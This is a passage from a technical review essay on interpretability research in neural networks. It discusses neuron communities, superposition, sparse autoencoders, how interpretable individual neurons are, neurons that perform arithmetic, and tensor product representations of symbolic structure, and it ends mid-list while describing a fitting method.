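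Shilov and colleagues also test each community on different stretches of its layers, so it has several chances to pass. A community with neurons in ten layers has 55 such stretches, counting single layers, so some communities will pass by luck. In the comparison with shuffled communities, which used only about 852,000 prompts, the real ones covered 9.94% and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Some of the shuffled communities' coverage probably comes from neurons that are nearly sufficient alone, since such a neuron keeps its effect in any group.

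The same experiment is evidence against graphs based on activation alone. When Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by the size of their activations and ignored their influence on the prediction, coverage fell to 2.72%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. The shuffled communities had an advantage because their neurons had already been selected for influence. Shilov and colleagues also did not test graphs based on correlations, like those Horta and colleagues built for image classifiers. Still, the result suggests that neurons can be highly active together without forming a group that matters to the output.

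The other 90% of prompts may depend on computations that involve too many neurons, or the search may have missed the right communities. Factual recall probably involves too many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

The search also has limits that its authors acknowledge. It examines only the last token of each prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons might process the 2 and the 5 at their own positions while others add them at the equals sign, and the graph could include only the neurons that do the adding. Another limit is that Leiden assigns each neuron to only one community.

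The results also depend on the choice of texts, because a behaviour that is rare in the data may produce too few coincidences to form a community. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million prompts for behaviours such as foreign grammar, programming and quiz questions. They suggest that models may devote small groups of neurons to common tasks that require an exact answer, such as closing a parenthesis. They did not test this idea, and their method also finds common tasks most easily.

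### Phrases, suppressed words and topics

To get an overview, Shilov and colleagues labeled the 5,281 communities from one resolution that had each passed on at least ten new prompts. For each community, they gave a language model, gpt-5.6-terra, up to 100 of these prompts, along with the predictions before and after ablation, and had it choose a label from a human-written list.

| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
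|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | Complete "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Token suppression | Make "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | Close a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Promote words about football | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | Finish a word from its first fragment | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Copy a name, add two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
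| Grammar | Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The few grammar communities apply to many prompts, while the more numerous topic communities are each useful only in texts about their topic.

Nearly all of these communities could count as concepts under a broad definition. The "an" community, for instance, responds in the same way to thousands of different sentences that share one feature. But few resemble the classes in an ontology. The community that suppresses "fraction" consists of two neurons in layer 29. Without them, the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" rises from 0.21 to 0.74. This gives no reason to think that the two neurons represent what a fraction is, and a program that reasons about fractions would not need them. The topic communities come closest to ordinary concepts, but even they are groups of neurons that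 make certain words more likely.

The method favours this outcome because it selects neurons by their influence on the next token, just before the model chooses it. It selects a neuron that represents the subject of a paragraph only if that neuron affects the choice. The communities in image classifiers tended to follow the output classes, so it is unsurprising that those in the language model follow the output tokens.

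The percentages are also rough. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, and that the classes only illustrate possible functions. The instructions to gpt-5.6-terra probably affected the results too. The model was told to prefer most other labels to the topic label when several fit, so 9.0% may be too low for topics. The model was also told what shares people had found for two of the labels in a review of 1,378 communities, and that much higher shares would mean it was applying the tests too loosely. The final shares for those two labels are therefore not an independent check on the review.

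### Groups that stand for countries and relations

Researchers have found groups that look more like ordinary concepts when they started with particular questions and used units other than neurons. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, questions such as what the capital of China is. Their units were features that sparse autoencoders had learned from the model's activations.

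Researchers built a graph by linking features in neighbouring layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a single prompt. When they removed features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text, the graph split into separate pieces. Some pieces seemed to represent a country and others a relation, such as "capital city".

Deng and colleagues switched off the piece for China, amplified the one for Nigeria, and asked about China again. The model answered as if the question had been about Nigeria. On questions about countries, such swaps worked 96% of the time for the country, 93% for the relation and 90% for both together. They worked much less often for operations on verbs, such as giving the past tense of "break", where the figures were 48%, 23% and 19%.

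Features can end up in the same piece simply because they are all active on the word "China" in one prompt. But Deng and colleagues ran the swaps on differently worded questions, so the pieces aren't tied to a single prompt. It is less certain that the pieces are named correctly. Automatic descriptions of the features in the pieces for Spain never mentioned Spain, and the researchers often chose pieces by the effect of switching them off. They also looked only for concepts they had put into the questions, so their results show that such groups exist, but not how much of the model works this way.

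### Neurons that add

Arithmetic provides the best example of a group of neurons that does the same abstract job in different settings. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 to 8, August's number, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though earlier work had shown that it represents the months as points on a circle, which suggested that it might move six steps round the circle instead.

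They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114. Across all the questions about months, the copied state produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced the name of a month. Copying the state from "6+8=" into a question about months could make the model answer "February".

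The addition takes place mainly in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues first found a small set of directions in the model's internal state that carries the answer. Each neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector, d, to that state, and they measured how much of this vector lies along those directions:

ω = ‖R d‖ / ‖d‖,

where R projects the vector onto them. The score is 1 if the neuron writes only along these directions and 0 if it does not write along them at all. For ordinary addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold that Feucht and colleagues chose by eye. The neurons that passed for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except for one hours neuron.

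Switching off the 28 neurons greatly reduced accuracy on all four tasks, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in layer 18 did much less harm:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

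The 28 neurons form smaller clusters, each of which represents the sum s as an angle on a circle, 360° × s/T, with a different period T for each cluster. For 18 + 4 = 22, the cluster with period 10 gives 792°, which is two full turns plus 72°. The sums 2, 12 and 32 would give the same angle, so this cluster identifies only the last digit. The cluster with period 20 rules out 12 and 32 but not 2, which a cluster with a longer period can exclude. Each neuron in a cluster contributes an arrow, and the sum of these arrows points roughly at the cluster's angle for s.

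The cluster with period 2 has only two neurons, which together signal whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. So "the sum is even" is a reasonable name for what this cluster detects, and it applies to months as well as numbers. Someone who had studied only the month questions, with a vocabulary of month names, would probably have missed it.

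Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that require counting forwards, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. They also have no good explanation for why, in some experiments, the weekday results make sense only if Monday counts as 5.

Shilov and colleagues checked the influence score against the neurons for addition and weekdays. The 40 most influential neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays. This supports the choice of neurons, but not the way the Leiden algorithm groups them. Better evidence for the grouping is that the search also found an eight-neuron community in layers 18 and 19 that passed testing on a range of addition prompts. One prompt mentions 43 active cases and ends with "40 at the border and". Ablating the community changes the next word from "three" to "four".

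### Communities for whole skills

Other researchers have looked for much larger groups of neurons that might correspond to skills such as language or reasoning. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off ten "functional networks" containing less than 2% of the neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, badly damaged its output. Switching off 15% of neurons at random made little difference. As with NeurFlow's core neurons, this shows that the neurons matter but does not test how they are grouped.

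Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided all the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into 5 to 20 modules, and sorted a collection of texts into the same modules. Their algorithm is designed to maximise a combined measure of how active neurons are on the texts in their own module and how similar the modules are in size. It scored better on this measure than standard clustering methods, which were not designed to maximise it. Since the researchers chose the number of modules and rewarded equal sizes, the division is not evidence that the models have that many natural parts.

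The results for skills conflict. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied three models of the Llama 2 family, using whole weight matrices as units, seven in each layer. They had ChatGPT list which of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning or empathy, each question in 174 datasets requires. They then pruned each model separately for each dataset to see which matrices kept most of their weights. From the skill lists and the pruning results, they built one graph linking skills that rely on the same matrices and another linking matrices that serve the same skills, and they looked for communities in both with the Louvain algorithm.

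The communities of skills did not match psychologists' four categories for those skills, which include memory and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance agreement, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08. Bhandari and colleagues also trained the models further on datasets that suited a particular community of matrices. Changing only that community gave no clear advantage over changing a random set, and changing all the matrices worked best. They conclude that skills are spread widely through the model. However, the "random" matrices were of the same type as those in the community and only one or two layers away, so they may have had similar functions.

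*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found much clearer divisions by looking at individual neurons. The researchers gave six larger models 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they estimated how much the answer would change if the neuron's activation were replaced with its activation on the other prompt in the pair. They then kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects for each task.

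Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the neurons they shared, the clusters largely matched the four domains (adjusted Rand index of 0.78).

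Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could explain some of the overlap. But the three kinds of reasoning separated only in models that could do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2, which cannot, showed only a division between language and everything else.

The size of the units may explain much of the disagreement. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for different domains are mostly in the same middle and late layers. A weight matrix in one of those layers serves several domains, so a graph of whole matrices could not separate the domains. The studies also used different models and defined skills differently, and a list of skills from ChatGPT may be a poor guide to what a multiple-choice question requires. Han and colleagues chose the tasks first and clustered those tasks, so their groups of neurons are not communities in the usual sense. Their result does not show that an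 algorithm would find the same four groups in a graph of neurons.

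## Are neurons the right units to group?

Researchers have grouped neurons, autoencoder features and whole weight matrices in language models, and the choice of unit affects what they find. A community of neurons is hard to interpret if each neuron has several unrelated meanings, and for some years many researchers thought that most neurons did. Work from 2026 has made neurons look like considerably better units, but much of it measures how few neurons a model needs rather than what those neurons mean.

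### The neuron for cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Many were easy to understand, such as neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. But one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers generated images that strongly activate this neuron to check whether it was responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared property.

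A polysemantic neuron's connections are also ambiguous. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. A graph of neurons has the same problem. The cat-and-car neuron could have strong edges to neurons for fur and to neurons for wheels, so a community-finding algorithm might put fur and wheels in the same group.

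Their proposed explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to represent concepts using fewer numbers than there are concepts. They gave each network a list of numbers, one for the strength of each concept, and trained it to compress the list into fewer numbers and then recover the original.

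Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. The network can give the concepts the vectors

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87),

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If only A is present, the network stores (1, 0). To read a concept back, it multiplies the stored numbers by that concept's vector, entry by entry, and adds the results. This gives 1 for A but −0.5 for both B and C, which should be zero. The errors are called interference. Because they are negative, a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes them, and the network recovers 1, 0, 0 exactly.

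The trick fails when concepts occur together. If A and B are both present at full strength, the network stores their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and reads back 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for the third concept, so A and B are each half as strong as they should be. If all three are present, the vectors cancel out and the network recovers nothing. How much this matters depends on how common the concepts are. If each occurs independently in 5% of inputs, then among inputs with at least one concept, only about 5% contain more than one. If each occurs in half of the inputs, the figure is 57%. In the experiments, networks stored only as many concepts as they had dimensions when concepts were common, and stored more when concepts were rare.

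The first stored number is 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, so it responds to all three concepts. On its own, it resembles a polysemantic neuron, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, a network could store two concepts in two neurons as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are only as many concepts as neurons, and the two vectors are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere.

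### Sparse autoencoders and the low scores of 2023

If concepts do overlap, one remedy is to look for the directions that represent them instead of studying individual neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* for a language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

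They trained sparse autoencoders to approximate the layer's activations as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

where x is the list of 512 activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the input. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at once. In the triangle example, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three corners and rewrite the stored pair (−0.5, 0.87) as "B, and nothing else". The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

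The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

Neurons did badly in a much larger study the same year, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and the researchers scored each description by how well it could be used to predict the neuron's activations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reports that only about 1,000 descriptions, or one in 300, scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

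Low scores are partly due to the tools used to explain neurons. GPT-4 described neurons less well than people did, and OpenAI found that scores rose with more capable explainers and with repeated revision of the explanations. A low score could mean that a neuron has no simple meaning or that it has one that GPT-4 failed to find.

### Circuits made of neurons

Autoencoder features became the usual units for tracing circuits, small parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons work just as well.

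Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". They ranked neurons by influence on 300 pairs of sentences, took the top ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs for each of four sentence types. To remove a neuron, they replaced its activation with its average over the data.

They measured faithfulness as

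(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_all − m_none),

where m is the right verb's lead over the wrong one in the model's raw scores, with the circuit alone, with no neurons and with all of them. Suppose that the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron removed, and 3.8 with only the circuit left. Faithfulness is then 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else. If that leaves a lead of 0.2, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, and about 200 neurons came close to both.

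Earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the output of the MLP block, where the next set of weights has already mixed the neurons' activations together. Circuits built from these outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations themselves. This is probably because the network applies its simple function to each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with neurons during training, while nothing similar favours the individual numbers in the output. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap with a better way of estimating influence.

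Agreement is a narrow test, since it involves one grammatical contrast in sentences built from templates. The researchers therefore asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Altering any other group except "state" also changed the top answer.

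These groups look more like steps in an argument than most of the communities the Leiden algorithm found in Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons and had an earlier study's categories to compare them with, so it is unclear whether an algorithm would have produced the same six groups. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster them.

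### What activates a neuron and what it adds

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap looked at their outputs instead. An MLP neuron may be active in very different texts, but it always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the model's internal state, with a negative multiple if the activation is negative.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in another about the Gospel of John. It makes "John" more likely in both cases. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

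Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the contributions with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words a change in the model's internal state would make the model more likely to output, by averaging the effect over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, so the 1% figure depends partly on an imperfect tool. Because the J-lens translates everything into words, it may also miss contributions that no word expresses.

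The 1% is also consistent with the low scores of 2023, which were for descriptions of what activates a neuron. The "John" neuron would score badly on that test but do well on the one behind the 1%. Which test matters depends on how one builds the graph. A co-activation graph would link the "John" neuron to neurons for hacking tools and scripture, while a graph based on influence is more likely to find the neurons that help it produce the name.

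Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports grouping neurons into communities that span several layers, because their members can add the same concept at different depths.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what activates them and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

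### Ninety per cent with one job

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes the boldest claim for neurons. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically, but now thinks the field misread the famous examples of superposition.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A neuron that does one thing when its activation is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative counts as two poles with one job each. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues at the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, including those that also have minor, closely related uses. Another 7% or so do two related things, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

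Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect new things during training by building on what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it responded to unrelated things.

Image classifiers provide a clearer test of the two explanations. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run short of neurons, smaller networks should have more of these mixed neurons. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300, and reports that the smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, not more mixed ones. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each. The improvements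 also made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, although the model's size and training data were the same.

Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too precisely, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool also assigned this neuron some unrelated functions, but on inspection the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". The tool missed this because it used only earlier text.

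"Related" risks becoming too loose a standard. Almost any two things can be connected through enough intermediate steps, and a shared history in training does not make them one concept for reasoning. A program that took the "iy" neuron's activity to mean "this text contains the letters iy" would be wrong about "do it yourself". In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

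Shilov and colleagues use the absolute value of a neuron's influence, and their graph has one node per neuron. If a neuron's two poles have different functions, the edges for both end at the same node, and the Leiden community-detection algorithm must assign the neuron to a single community. Giving each pole its own node would double the size of the graph but avoid this problem.

### Descriptions that predict a neuron

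*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest (7.8%) of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Evidently, most neurons can be ignored for any given token, so explanations should focus on the strong activations.

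Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Given a neuron's written description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. A slightly wrong description can still pass such a test, as in the image studies that compared bedrooms with roads. In a harder test, the model had to predict the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was highly active. Substituting these predictions for the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Texts written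 from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture at least one real cause of activation.

*NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several distinct patterns, or modes. It splits a neuron's strongest activations by mode and revises the description of each mode based on how the neuron responds. In three open language models, these descriptions matched the activations better than single descriptions written in one pass. A community-finding algorithm might therefore do better with modes, rather than whole neurons, as its nodes.

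Inspecting one prompt at a time can also make neurons look less interpretable than they are. *Do we need sparsity afterall* found that some influential neurons in Gemma 2 2B seemed polysemantic on a single prompt but could become interpretable when compared across prompts that differed only slightly.

### A smaller share but a larger number

The 7.8% figure comes from one model and leaves out part of it. Each layer has a shared expert that is always on, alongside the experts that the router picks, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Inneratom-ai calculate that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss.

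They also tested 23 open models with that 2.9% as the limit. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose twentyfold:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
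|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The number of neurons matters more than their share of the total for someone who wants to understand a model's reasons. These figures are far above Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, but the two studies measured different things. Arora and colleagues required only that the model keep choosing the right form of a verb, and they held the other neurons at their average values. In the study that produced these figures, the model had to preserve its predictions in general, with the other neurons set to zero.

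Shilov and colleagues searched for communities in a graph of 150 neurons per prompt, from a model about the size of the largest Granite. They chose neurons by influence, which should require fewer than choosing by activation, but the table suggests that 150 may still leave out much of what supports a typical prediction.

Inneratom-ai found that expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective when measured only on the tokens they receive. In two models, it sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity may therefore come from the router's sorting of tokens rather than from the neurons themselves. Inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where a token's identity has less effect on which expert receives it.

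The choice of text could also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, Testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results came from, and would like to see tests on nonsense, attempts to break a model's safety training, and new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A description that works on familiar text is of limited use if the neuron behaves differently in the unusual cases that people most want to understand.

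### Why sparsity is not meaning

Even if only a few neurons are active at once, each of them may have many meanings. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 10,000 concepts, and each concept activates five neurons picked at random. The code is extremely sparse, since a single concept activates only 0.5% of the layer. But there are 50,000 concept-neuron pairs, so the average neuron responds to 50 unrelated concepts and can't be named after any one of them.

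Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict the word after A but must split its probability equally among three words for the other inputs. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour a neuron that responds to both A and B, even if they have nothing in common.

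Arora and colleagues' circuits and the 7.8% result are both evidence of sparsity, so they cannot show whether each neuron has a single meaning. Stronger evidence on that question comes from work on what neurons add, how later parts of the model use them, and whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour.

### Grouping features or whole states

Autoencoder features are the main alternative, and Deng and colleagues found useful communities of them for countries and relations. But a researcher has to choose how many features the autoencoder will have. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. Larger autoencoders tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. A general feature may also fail to activate where a more specific one does, a fault known as absorption. If "animal" does not activate on pictures of dogs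 because "dog" is active, a graph will not show the link between them. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, which suggests that the features are not just products of one training run. They leave open whether models are really made of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

Autoencoders also leave out part of what a model does. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best autoencoders' approximations usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders may have improved since, but neurons have no such error because they are part of the model.

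Combining features is also difficult. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that the tokens on which two features are both active can express a concept that neither feature has alone. The researchers wrote rules for such overlaps and looked for the unit that best covered the tokens each rule accepted. In 24 of 37 cases, that unit was a third, much larger feature. A language model checked 23 of these features and classified 12 as unrelated in meaning. For instance, a rule for farming terms led to a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

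Another approach looks for recurring states of the whole population of neurons rather than for separate parts. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues proposed it in 2025 and called it "neural chunking". A chunk is a pattern of activations that appears in much the same form whenever a certain word or kind of phrase occurs. With labelled examples, researchers can find a chunk by averaging the activations over all the occurrences. To test whether the network uses it, they can insert the pattern while the network processes a different text and see whether the output changes as expected.

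A chunk includes silent neurons as well as active ones, and the same neuron can belong to any number of chunks. In the triangle example, neither of the two stored numbers identifies a concept by itself, but the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are easy to tell apart. But when A and B combine, they produce (0.5, 0.87), a new state that would need its own chunk, whereas an autoencoder can describe it as A plus B. Twenty concepts that combine freely can produce more than a million states, too many to catalogue unless the network builds them from parts in some regular way.

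## Do networks combine concepts the way symbols combine?

Some networks combine concepts the way symbols combine, to a good approximation, at least on tasks with a clear structure. Researchers have replaced a network's internal vectors with sums of parts, each tied to a position, and the network's answers barely changed. Moving a part from one position to another also changed the answer as intended. It is less certain which positions a network tracks and whether it can handle combinations that were not in its training data.

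### The binding problem

Suppose a researcher has found and named communities for "cats", "dogs" and "chase". All three are active both when the network reads "cats chase dogs" and when it reads "dogs chase cats", so a list of active concepts cannot distinguish the two sentences. Adding up a vector for each concept doesn't distinguish them either, because the order of addition makes no difference. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network has to represent each concept's place in the structure, or it will also confuse 4 − 7 with 7 − 4.

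One solution is to have a separate concept for every combination of noun and position, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But 10,000 nouns in 20 positions would require 200,000 concepts, and learning to handle a new noun as a subject wouldn't help the network handle it as an object.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued against neural networks as models of the mind. Their premise is that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to have one thought implies the ability to have others with related contents. Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. This is easy to explain if the mind is a symbol system, which builds both thoughts from the same three symbols by the same rule. A network with separate units for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" could represent one thought without being able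 to represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought, although a network might be the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

*Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for neural networks. If they cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of thought, but if they explain it by implementing a symbol system, they are not an alternative to one. Several researchers proposed networks meant to escape the dilemma, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether they did. If a trained network did implement a symbol system, it would be easier to explain, because its decisions could be read symbolically.

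### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky proposed one answer, briefly in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). A structure consists of fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are their positions. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject. Each filler and role has its own vector. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. Adding up the bound pairs gives a tensor product representation of the whole structure.

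Take the vectors

cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1),

and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. Binding "cats" to the subject role gives (1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (1, 1, 2, 2).

| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the nouns | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Subject, bound to its role | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Object, bound to its role | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
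| Sum of the bound pairs | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The plain sums are the same, but the sums of bound pairs differ. The nouns can also be recovered from a sum of bound pairs. With these role vectors, the subject is the average of the first two numbers followed by the average of the last two. For "cats chase dogs" this gives (1, 2), which is "cats". The object is half the difference within each pair, which gives (3, 1), or "dogs". Recovery is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

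*Learning to See Analogies* (2020) points out a drawback of Smolensky's method, which is that the bound result is larger than the vectors that went into it. Binding a filler vector of 100 numbers to a role vector of 50 produces 5,000 numbers. Smolensky presented the method as a way to represent symbolic structures in a network, but he also raised the possibility of networks learning such representations by themselves.

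### Fitting a formula to a network

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether they do. Their method, DISCOVER, dates from *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which used it on recurrent networks, a design that reads its input one item at a time. DISCOVER approximates the network's vector for an input as

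E ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where each fᵢ is a filler vector, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication described above. The matrix W mixes the resulting numbers and brings them to the right length, and b is a constant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run many inputs through the trained network and record its vectors.
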